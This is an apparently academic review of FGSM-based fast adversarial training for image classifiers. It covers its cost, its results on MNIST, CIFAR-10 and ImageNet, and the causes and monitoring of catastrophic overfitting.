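α·J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·J(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" weights the clean and adversarial losses equally, with α = 0.5, and tries no other value because this one worked well enough. In PyTorch, failing to clear the parameter gradients left over from computing the attack accidentally produces the same mixture, at twice the learning rate.

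To first order, the sign step raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁. Substituting this for the second loss gives

J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·ε‖g‖₁.

The mixed objective is therefore approximately the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. The penalty's weight is ε/2 at α = 0.5 and ε if all training images are adversarial. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the result for α = 0.5 and any norm. With an ℓ2 attack, the penalty is on ‖g‖₂, a method Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 as double backpropagation.

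Minimising such a penalty directly means differentiating g again with respect to the weights. FGSM training gets the same effect from two ordinary passes. With δ fixed at ε·sign(g), the weight gradient on the perturbed image is, to first order,

∇θJ(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ ∇θJ(θ, x, y) + ε·∇θ‖g‖₁,

because the derivative of ‖g‖₁ is the derivative of g weighted by the signs of g, and δ already contains those signs.

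To test the equivalence, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained otherwise identical convolutional networks with each method. The two methods gave closely matching average gradient norms, vulnerability and clean accuracy as ε varied. PGD training gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. The experiments used values of ε far below 8/255, though, and the approximation gets worse as ε grows. In the worked CIFAR-10 case at 8/255, the penalty with α = 0.5 is 0.63, and curvature can raise or lower the true objective by up to 0.38.

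The penalty also does not account for gradient masking, which lowers the mixed objective without shortening the input gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found gradient masking in an ImageNet network whose gradients were longer on average than those of an ordinary network, whereas a gradient penalty should make them shorter.

On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues gave adversarial images a smaller share of the total weight, 23%. Half the images in each batch were adversarial, but each had a weight of 0.3, against 1 for a clean image. They found that including both kinds of image in each batch was important when using batch normalisation. They also trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 steps, mainly so that several experiments could start from the same network.

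### What it achieved on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues first applied the mixed objective to a maxout network that already used dropout. Its error on unaltered test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 images, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

They then increased the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%. With it, the error on clean validation images barely changed after a while, but the error on adversarial ones kept changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop. Five runs on all 60,000 training images gave an error of 0.77% four times and 0.83% once, an average of 0.782%. The drop from 1.14% to 0.782% is about 36 fewer mistakes, which is harder to attribute to chance, though part of it may come from the new stopping rule. The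 average was the best published result for networks that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, but it was not statistically different from the previous best of 0.79%.

The effect on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 was much larger:

| Training of the maxout network | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Random noise of +ε or −ε on each pixel | 86.2% |
| Uniform random noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% |
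| Mixed objective with FGSM | 17.9% |

The two noise runs were controls, and they show that large perturbations alone do not help. Random changes mostly cancel in their effect on the loss, whereas every component of the sign step increases it. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as searching the noisy examples for the hardest ones.

The 17.9% error rate was measured with the same attack used in training, and the paper reports no multi-step attack. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%. FGSM examples computed on the original network gave the adversarially trained one an error rate of 19.6%, slightly higher than the 17.9% from examples computed with its own gradients. Tramèr and colleagues later cited this difference as an early hint of gradient masking.

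On ImageNet, however, Kurakin and colleagues found that training on one-step examples reduced clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. They suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, so it helps a model that overfits a small dataset but hurts one that still makes many errors on its training data.

### Counting the passes

Ordinary training takes one pass per batch, to compute the weight gradient. Each attack step adds another pass, so FGSM training takes two and PGD-K training takes K + 1. PGD-10 training therefore takes 11 passes per batch, 5.5 times as many as FGSM training.

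The count assumes that an input gradient and a weight gradient take the same time to compute, which is about right in practice. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, timed both kinds of training on the same network and graphics card. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 25.4 seconds with FGSM and 104.9 seconds with PGD-7, a ratio of 4.1, close to the 4 expected from the pass counts of 2 and 8.

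In principle, the mixed objective doesn't need a third pass, because the clean pass that computes g for the attack can also compute the weight gradient for the clean half of the loss. *Fast AdvProp* tried to recycle gradients this way and found that training became unstable. It attributes the instability to batch normalisation, which used running statistics during the attack but batch statistics during the update.

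### "Free" adversarial training

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) went further and removed the separate attack pass. Backpropagation works from the loss back towards the input. Once it has computed the gradients of all the weights, one more step of the same calculation gives the input gradient, so one pass can update both the weights and the perturbation.

A single such pass per batch would produce a perturbation and never use it. Their method, Free-m, therefore trains on the same batch m times in a row. Each repetition does the following:

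1. It runs one pass on x + δ and obtains both gradients.
2. It updates the weights with the weight gradient.
3. It adds ε·sign(g) to δ and clips every component to the range from −ε to ε.

The perturbation is always one update behind the weights, since its gradient is computed before they change. When a new batch arrives, δ keeps its value from the previous batch, even though it was computed for different images. To keep total computation constant, Free-m divides the number of epochs by m, so with m = 8 the network goes through the dataset an eighth as many times.

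Shafahi and colleagues compared the versions on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using a wide residual network:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free-2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free-4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free-8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free-10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

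Free-8 matched PGD-7's robustness in about a seventh of the time, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, it beat PGD-7 on both robustness and clean accuracy. Repeating each batch might make a network forget earlier images, so Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of repeating batches in ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell as m increased, but even at m = 16 it stayed above the PGD-7 network's 87.25%.

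The method takes no extra time only when compared with an ordinary training run of 780 minutes. Researchers still use it, for example to train the robust models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

### Why researchers set FGSM training aside

By 2019 few researchers considered plain FGSM training a serious defence. Mądry and colleagues had trained the same wide network on three kinds of CIFAR-10 images and attacked each version with a budget of 8/255:

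| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, which is the sign of label leaking. Under PGD its accuracy fell to zero, slightly below that of the ordinary network. A smaller network gave the same result. Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces, which the network can overfit. They limited this conclusion to large budgets, because at small ones the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

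The earlier random-start attack of Tramèr and colleagues had not solved the problem either, and training on PGD examples became standard despite the extra computation it requires.

### The 2020 recipe

Wong and colleagues noticed something odd about "free" training. It takes FGSM steps of full size ε, and yet its networks resist PGD. One difference from plain FGSM training is that each step starts from the perturbation left by the previous one. They saw little reason why a perturbation made for other images should be a good starting point, and guessed that any non-zero start would do. Their version draws a random one:

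```
for each batch (x, y):
    delta = uniform random between -eps and eps, for each component
    g     = gradient of J(θ, x + delta, y) with respect to x
    delta = clip(delta + 1.25 * eps * sign(g), -eps, eps)
    update θ on x + delta
```

The printed algorithm omits the limits on pixel values, which an implementation has to add. For a budget of 8/255, the step size of 1.25ε is 10/255. A component that starts above −0.25ε and moves up exceeds the budget, and clipping returns it to ε. This happens to 62.5% of components. The rest end up spread uniformly between 0.25ε and ε, so the average change is about 0.86ε.

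Wong and colleagues also took two general training techniques from DAWNBench, a competition to train networks quickly and cheaply. The first is a cyclic learning rate, which rises linearly from zero to a maximum, here 0.2, over the first half of training and falls back to zero over the second half. It reduces the number of epochs from hundreds to tens. The second is mixed-precision arithmetic, which does much of the calculation with 16-bit numbers that recent graphics cards process faster. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a medium-sized residual network, on a single GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 128 images, a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0005.

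The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over three runs. The attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
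| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free-8 with the same speed-ups | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 with the same speed-ups | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Both the previous-batch start and the random start worked, which supports the guess. The zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a collapse that can also happen with this recipe at other settings.

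In Wong and colleagues' experiments, training with a single FGSM step gave less robustness than training with PGD-7, which reached a robust accuracy 4.6 points higher than the best FGSM run with the same speed-ups. Their conclusion that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training holds if the comparison is with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker test. These robust accuracies may all be too high, because Croce and Hein later found that AutoAttack nearly always gives lower values than papers report.

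On MNIST, they trained two small networks with ε = 0.3, one on FGSM examples and one on PGD examples. They then used mixed-integer programming to determine exactly which test images had no adversarial example within 0.1, so this result does not depend on the strength of an attack. The share of such images was 96.8% for FGSM training and 96.7% for PGD training. The calculation was too slow at the full budget of 0.3, where accuracy under a PGD attack was 88.8% for FGSM training and 89.9% for PGD training.

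On MNIST they also compared their random start with that of Tramèr and colleagues, whose random and gradient steps are each ε/2. Over ten runs, training with the older method averaged 34.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed. A uniform start with a full step averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation below one point. Most of the improvement came from the uniform start, which averaged 72.9% with the half-size step.

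### What the single step saved

The best-known figure from the 2020 paper is that a CIFAR-10 network reached 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, when PGD training had taken about 80 hours. Most of that reduction has nothing to do with FGSM. Wong and colleagues also measured how long the other methods needed to reach 45% with the same speed-ups:

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
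|---|---|---|---|
| Original PGD-7 | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| PGD-7 with speed-ups | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |
| Free-8 with speed-ups | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| FGSM with speed-ups | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |

The total training time fell by a factor of about 780. Speeding up PGD-7 accounts for a factor of 284, because the shorter schedule cut the number of epochs by a factor of 20.5 and each epoch ran 13.9 times faster. The epochs ran faster because of mixed precision and a smaller network with different code, but the measurements don't show how much each contributed. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8.

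This last factor is 2.8, even though a PGD-7 epoch takes about four times as much computation as an FGSM epoch, because FGSM training needed more epochs. It needed 15 epochs of 2 passes, or 30 passes per image, while PGD-7 needed 10 epochs of 8 passes, or 80. Free-8 also needed 80 passes per image, in 80 epochs of 1 pass, and took the same time as PGD-7. It had lost its speed advantage over PGD-7 because it gained less from the cyclic learning rate.

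On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on four graphics cards for 15 epochs. They used small images in the first epochs and larger ones later, and removed weight decay from the batch normalisation layers. They compared the result with Free-4 on its original schedule:

| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
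| Free-4 | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
| FGSM | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
| Free-4 | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

Robust accuracy was similar, but the FGSM networks lost 3.5 to 5 points of clean accuracy. The training times are not quite comparable, because only the FGSM runs used mixed precision. With mixed precision for both, Free-4 took 38.8 hours, which reduces FGSM's speed advantage from 4.3 times to 3.2 times. Much of the remaining advantage comes from the shorter schedule and smaller images. A "free" run with three repetitions, the same speed-ups and the same number of passes as FGSM training reached at most 27.8% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Wong and colleagues did not tune that run and warn against concluding that "free" training cannot use the faster schedule.

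## Recognising and explaining the collapse of robustness during training

The networks that scored zero in the 2020 results had been partly robust earlier in the same run. Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. It can happen within a single epoch, and it is easy to miss because the network still withstands FGSM and its clean accuracy rises.

### The signature

Pan retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, had earlier followed a similar network epoch by epoch and seen the collapse at about epoch 23.

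| Measurement | Before | After | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy (Pan) | 44% | 11% | 100 batches |
| Clean accuracy (Pan) | 73% | 80% | 100 batches |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD-10's (Pan) | 0.82 | 0.00 | 100 batches |
| PGD accuracy (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 40.1% | 0.0% | one epoch |
| FGSM accuracy (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 43.5% | 86.7% | one epoch |
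| Gradient alignment (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 0.95 | 0.05 | one epoch |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the input gradient at x and the gradient at a random point within the budget around x. It equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout that region. A value near 0 means the two gradients are almost perpendicular, so the gradient at x is of little use for predicting how the loss behaves a short distance away.

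Images lose robustness at different times during the collapse. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and recorded when the network stopped classifying each one correctly under PGD-10. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median failure. While the network was still robust, these images already had smaller margins: the correct class had a median logit lead of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest. The images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network (rank correlation 0.48).

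In catastrophic overfitting, the network overfits to an attack, whereas in ordinary overfitting it does well on its training images and badly on new ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) makes this distinction, and in its experiments accuracy against FGSM jumped on both training and test images. The same collapse occurred in training with DF∞-1, another single-step attack, so it is not limited to FGSM. Robust overfitting is a different problem, in which test accuracy under PGD declines gradually over many epochs, even in PGD training.

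The budget has a large effect on whether a run collapses. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. Wong and colleagues' random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 the final robust accuracy was 0%. "Free" training and PGD-2 training also collapsed, but at larger budgets than plain FGSM. On ImageNet at 6/255, by contrast, the random-start run collapsed after three epochs and the plain FGSM run did not, though each run used only one random seed.

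A model can also recover from a collapse. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li et al. (2020) compared two random-start runs, one that seemed healthy throughout and one that collapsed at about epoch 26 of 30. When they tested both every ten batches, they found that the first run had also collapsed but had recovered within a few batches, so tests at the end of each epoch had missed it. Recovery becomes less reliable in long runs. Of 25 random-start runs scheduled for 100 epochs, none got past epoch 70 without a collapse.

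### What to monitor, and the cost of each check

The most direct way to detect a collapse is to measure PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. Pan counts a collapse when this accuracy drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy stays above 30%. The last condition excludes runs in which training fails altogether.

Attacking 1,000 validation images with PGD-10 takes about 10,000 image passes. An epoch of FGSM training on 49,000 images takes 98,000, so one check per epoch adds about 10% to the training computation. Checking every 100 batches of 128 images would add about 39%. Li and colleagues used a single random validation batch every 20 batches, which adds about 25% if the attack has ten steps. Small samples make the estimate noisier, but a drop of 30 points is visible in 128 images.

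Several other checks look at the shape of the loss instead of the accuracy:

| Check | What it compares | Extra passes per image checked | When it moved in published runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out PGD-10 | Accuracy now and earlier | 10 | During the collapse |
| Attack-direction cosine | The training attack and a PGD attack | About 10 | 200–300 batches before |
| Gradient alignment | Gradients at x and at a random nearby point | 1 | About 50 batches before |
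| PertAlign | Gradients before and after the attack step | 0 | About 50 batches before |
| Abnormal examples | Losses before and after the attack step | 0 for plain FGSM | After PertAlign |

PertAlign, short for perturbation alignment, comes from Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*. Training already computes the input gradient g at the point where the attack starts. The backward pass for the weight update then runs through the whole network on the perturbed image, and extending it by one layer gives the input gradient g′ there as well. PertAlign is the cosine between g and g′. For a small step of size α in direction v, with H the Hessian of the loss,

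1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2)·‖h⊥‖², where h = Hv/‖g‖₂ and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to g.

A drop in PertAlign therefore means that the gradient changes direction along the step. In the CIFAR-10 run that Teymourian and colleagues plot, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall at batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated at about batch 3,825. This warning of about 50 batches is long enough for an automatic response but too short for a person watching the log to react.

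The formula applies only to small steps, and a full FGSM step is long. It also omits the part of the curvature that points along g. If the gradient shrinks to a tenth of its length without changing direction, PertAlign stays at 1 even though the attack has lost most of its effect by the end of the step.

The share of abnormal adversarial examples is another check that needs almost no computation. An adversarial example is abnormal if the attack lowers its loss instead of raising it. Plain FGSM training already computes the loss on the original image and on the perturbed one, so the code only has to compare the two losses for each image. With a random start, the first loss is computed on the noisy image, so the check needs an extra forward pass on the original image. For this check and for PertAlign, both passes should use the same batch normalisation statistics and the same dropout mask.

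Pan found a longer warning period by testing every 50 batches. The cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. Statistics recorded once per epoch were much less useful. Measures of rising variance and autocorrelation gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapsed runs, and a 15-point gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy also occurred in healthy runs.

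### Why three-step PGD misleads

Monitoring with PGD-3 saves time, but it can make a collapse look like an improvement. In Pan's collapsing network, accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the network.

This is gradient masking. After the collapse, the gradient near the image leads towards points where the loss is low, and a short attack ends before it can escape them. Three steps of 2/255 also move a pixel by at most 6/255, so an attack that starts at the image cannot reach the edge of the budget. Ten steps can reach the edge and change direction on the way.

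PGD-10 can also miss the collapse. One collapsed network in Pan's experiments kept 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Its attack-direction cosine of 0.055 revealed the problem. In another network, validation PGD-10 accuracy (59.2%) and the cosine (0.854) both looked healthy, but test accuracy under PGD-50 was 25.6%. Pan says that this network had memorised the validation distribution, which is puzzling because the validation images were not part of the training set. Its high clean accuracy was a warning sign, at 92.6% compared with about 80% for healthy runs of the same method. A sudden gain in clean accuracy during adversarial training is a good reason to run AutoAttack.

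### Lost local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trace the collapse to the linear approximation behind FGSM. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so a single step maximised the loss almost as well as many steps did. This was no longer true once gradient alignment fell to 0.05.

The smoothness bound shows how bad this can get. Suppose that the loss has constant curvature −μ along the step, with μ positive. The change in the loss is then

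ε‖g‖₁ − (μ/2)ε²d,

which is negative once μ exceeds 2‖g‖₁/(εd). In the worked CIFAR-10 case, with ‖g‖₁ = 40 and ε = 8/255, that threshold is 0.83. Beyond it the attack lowers the loss, and the network trains on images that are easier than the originals. The threshold halves when ε doubles, which fits the finding that larger budgets collapse more readily. It also falls as ‖g‖₁ falls, and shortening the gradient is what FGSM training does to first order. Successful training may therefore reduce the amount of curvature needed to defeat its own attack.

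Both gradients are available during training, so we can measure the change in slope directly:

r = sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁

The ratio r is the slope of the loss at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. Teymourian and colleagues use a running average of r to choose step sizes. If the slope changes at a constant rate along the step, the loss changes by ε‖g‖₁(1 + r)/2. The step then has its full first-order effect at r = 1, has half that effect at r = 0, and lowers the loss when r is below −1. Unlike PertAlign, r also falls when the gradient shrinks without changing direction.

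To see how a network becomes so non-linear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer of four filters. At 10/255 it collapsed just as a ResNet did. One of its filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing a pixel with its neighbours and strongly amplifies noise. On a clean image this filter's output was mostly negative, so most of its ReLUs were off. Adding a little random noise switched on nearly half of them.

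For a network with one such filter and equal output weights, gradient alignment is the cosine k/√(nm), where n ReLUs are on at the image, m at the noisy point and k at both. If 20 are on at the image and 500 at the noisy point, including all of the original 20, the cosine is 20/√10,000 = 0.2. The noise has barely changed the image, but most of the new gradient passes through ReLUs that contributed nothing to the old one.

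When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse. This is good evidence that the filter caused the non-linearity in the small network. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks. Pan's attempt to reverse the damage in a ResNet-18 suggests that the damage in deep networks is spread across many weights. Restoring the 20% of weight tensors that accounted for the most change raised validation PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

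Their theory also explains why FGSM training starts well. In a wide single-layer network with random weights, gradient alignment is at least 0.5, and their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. The theory does not explain why alignment later falls close to zero during training, and the remaining explanations are mostly attempts to answer that.

### Overfitting to one step size

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) attribute the collapse to FGSM training using only perturbations of the maximum size. The network never trains on the points between the image and the end of the step, so it can classify the end point correctly while a distorted decision boundary leaves some points in between misclassified.

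Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many sizes, including negative ones that move against the gradient. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at 6/255 and −2/255. A step a quarter the size of the training budget therefore reduced accuracy more than one three times as long. They call this pattern epsilon overfitting and say that it arises when the training perturbations are large and vary little in size or direction.

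The pattern may also explain part of the PGD-3 result. If the gradient's signs stay the same, three steps of 2/255 pass through the harmful region and end at 6/255, where Teymourian and colleagues' network was accurate. An attack that tests the image after every step and saves any misclassified version would avoid this problem. The two measurements come from different networks, so the connection is only plausible.

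Training only on perturbations of maximum size cannot be the whole cause of the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD-10 training but moved every finished perturbation to a corner of the permitted box, where every component has its maximum size. They were testing a suggestion by Wong and colleagues that a random start helps because it makes the perturbations more diverse, whereas FGSM always goes to a corner. No collapse followed, and robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Epsilon overfitting therefore needs both a fixed perturbation size and a single gradient that makes the end point predictable.

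They proposed instead that the random start works by shortening the average perturbation. In support, they trained plain FGSM with a step of 7/255, which gives a perturbation of about the same Euclidean length as the random start does. With early stopping, it reached 45.35% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, object that a later method avoids the collapse with perturbations longer than FGSM's, which means that shorter steps help but are not necessary.

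Abnormal adversarial examples may explain how a small distortion of the decision boundary grows. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, found some of them before the collapse, when the boundary was only slightly distorted. Training on them distorts the boundary further, which produces more of them. When Lin added a penalty that suppressed these examples, the collapse did not happen, so they are more than a symptom of it. However, Teymourian and colleagues found that their share rose later than PertAlign fell. Both findings could be true if abnormal examples appear early in small numbers and become common only after the loss has started to curve.

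### Non-robust features in the data

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that becoming non-linear helps the network because robust features are hard to learn, and the collapse lets it reach a low training loss with easier, non-robust ones. They acknowledge that identifying these features in real photographs would amount to solving the robustness problem, so they added artificial ones.

They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own coarse pattern, with a value of +1 or −1 at every pixel, and added β times the pattern to each image of that class. They then ran FGSM training with different values of β and ε. At ε = 4/255 and 6/255, training on the original images does not collapse. On the altered images, the result depended on β:

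- For β far below ε, robust accuracy was about the same as on the original images.
- For β far above ε, it was high, because an attack is too small to hide the pattern.
- For β close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

In the last case, the pattern identifies the class perfectly on clean images, but it is a poor feature for robustness because an attack can cancel most of it.

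To find out which features the networks used, they trained with β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255 and tested separately on images with the right patterns, without patterns, and with patterns that belonged to other classes. An ordinary network relied on the patterns alone. Its accuracy was almost perfect with the right ones, no better than chance without them, and near zero with the wrong ones. A PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the photographs. The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and began to behave like the ordinary network.

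This experiment gives stronger evidence than a measurement taken during a collapse, because it tests a suspected cause by changing it. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated it on four other datasets, with a larger network and with ℓ2 perturbations. The experiment proves that such features can cause a collapse, but not that they cause the one at 8/255 on unaltered CIFAR-10. The features are also not enough at every budget, since no value of β produced a collapse at 2/255.

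### Forgotten cross-class features

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) study features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps to separate both vehicles from the animal classes, but it also raises the score of the wrong vehicle. They argue that once the training loss is low, a network can lower it further by dropping such features, which makes the network less robust.

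To measure this, they record how much each feature in the network's last hidden layer contributes to the score of the correct class, and average these contributions over the adversarial images of that class. They then take the cosine between the averages for every pair of classes and add up the positive values. During single-step training, this sum rose along with robust accuracy, then fell to 2.1 when the network's robustness collapsed.

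The evidence on catastrophic overfitting is only correlational, and the score tracks robustness only loosely. In Wei and colleagues' ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, the score fell from 25.6 to 9.0 between the best and the last epoch, but robust accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 42.5%. The low score after a collapse could also result from the collapse, because it comes from adversarial images that the network now gets wrong. Their theorems concern a linear classifier, in which the gradient of each logit is constant, so they don't cover a sudden loss of local linearity.

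### A backdoor-like trigger

A backdoor attack plants a small pattern, called a trigger, in some training images so that the model learns to associate it with a class. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, propose that FGSM perturbations come to act as such triggers. FGSM uses the true label, so its perturbation can carry information about the class. The network then develops one pathway that responds to the perturbation and another that responds to the original image. This resembles Kurakin and colleagues' explanation of label leaking, which covered accuracy on attacked images, but extends it to the loss of robustness.

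Zhao and colleagues compared the sign patterns that the attack produced for different classes at a budget of 16/255. The classes had clearly different distributions in a stable network at epoch 5, but the distributions overlapped in the collapsed network at epoch 20. The researchers take this overlap as a sign that a separate pathway dominates the gradient. This step is hard to follow, because a trigger that identifies the class should also differ between classes. They respond that the perturbations still contain a component common to each class.

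They tested this by tracking the average perturbation of each class and adding a term to the training objective that pushes perturbations away from it. Random-start FGSM training then ended with 34.0% accuracy under PGD-10 instead of 0%. However, the term depends on the signs of the gradient, and ordinary backpropagation through a sign function gives a gradient of zero. The term's effect must therefore depend on how the implementation handles that step, so it is difficult to say what the experiment changed.

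The other similarities they list are behavioural, in that backdoored and collapsed networks both do well on images that carry the special pattern and badly under other attacks. Many networks not trained for robustness also fail under other attacks, so the comparison rests mostly on the first similarity. An earlier result showed that FGSM accuracy can rise above clean accuracy even when the training attack does not use true labels, which is evidence against a trigger that needs them.

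### Weight drift

Besides the current weights w, Pan saved their exponential moving average w̄, which moves 0.05% of the way towards w after every update. During the collapse, the PGD-10 accuracy of the current weights dropped from 44% to 11%, while that of the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46%.

Pan then tested networks on the straight line between the two:

w(a) = w̄ + a·(w − w̄), for a between 0 and 1,

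and generated new attacks at each point. For the six pairs saved after the collapse, moving from the average to the current weights removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, with the sharpest drop at a between 0.6 and 0.8. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line and was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that the training loss hardly registers this direction. Its gradient therefore neither causes the movement nor reverses it, and the weights drift along the line under the random noise of training.

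Caution is needed with these measurements because a change in loss that looks small as a percentage could still matter for training. Pan trained with a label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over all ten classes. Under the usual definition, the lowest possible loss is then about 1.44, and a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, a band of 7.5% either side of 1.8 covers nearly a third of the range between those two values.

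The average would also stay robust just after a sudden collapse under any of these explanations, because 100 updates later the weights from after the collapse make up only about 5% of it. Its behaviour over longer periods is better evidence. In 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from Pan and Yao's benchmark, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and did not collapse within the 100 epochs in the other seven. By then it consisted mostly of weights from after the collapse, so averaging must have cancelled some of the harmful change.

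Random drift doesn't explain the collapse of plain FGSM training well, even though Pan made the main measurements there. Pan's mathematical argument assumes that the drift has no persistent direction, but Pan says this fails for plain FGSM, where the drift eventually carries the average along with it. A persistent direction implies that something in training pushes the weights that way. All three plain FGSM runs also collapsed within three epochs of each other, which looks more like a systematic push than chance, although the shared learning-rate schedule could have set the timing. Random drift is a more convincing explanation for Pan's own training method, where only half of the runs collapsed.

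### Which explanations can be true together

Lost local linearity is compatible with all the other explanations because it describes how the attack fails without specifying the cause. Epsilon overfitting describes the same change in more detail, showing where along the step the loss rises and falls. Non-robust features could be the cause. If so, the network benefits from using easy features, the fixed single step allows the loss to curve, and a large enough budget makes the curvature sufficient to defeat the attack. No single experiment has followed this whole sequence on unaltered images.

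The feature explanation and random drift are competing accounts of what moves the weights. If the collapse is a shortcut to a lower loss, the training loss should fall as robustness collapses, whereas if it is drift, the loss should stay level and the collapse should come at different times in different runs. Pan's measurements along a line support drift, but the doubling of FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded supports a shortcut. A better test would measure the loss without label smoothing along the path the weights actually take, rather than along a straight line from an average.

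Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues think the easy information comes from non-robust features in the images, whereas Zhao and colleagues think it comes from triggers in the perturbations. Both could contribute, but the experiments with injected patterns show that changing the images alone can cause a collapse at a budget where FGSM training is otherwise stable.

Networks can recover quickly from the collapse, and explanations based on forgetting have to account for this. Li and colleagues trained with plain FGSM and switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever PGD accuracy dropped suddenly. Robustness returned each time, far faster than a network could learn it from scratch. The collapsed network must therefore have kept most of what robust classification needs, at least for a while. This fits a masked gradient or a small change in the weights better than it fits Wei and colleagues' description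 of features that the network has almost completely forgotten.

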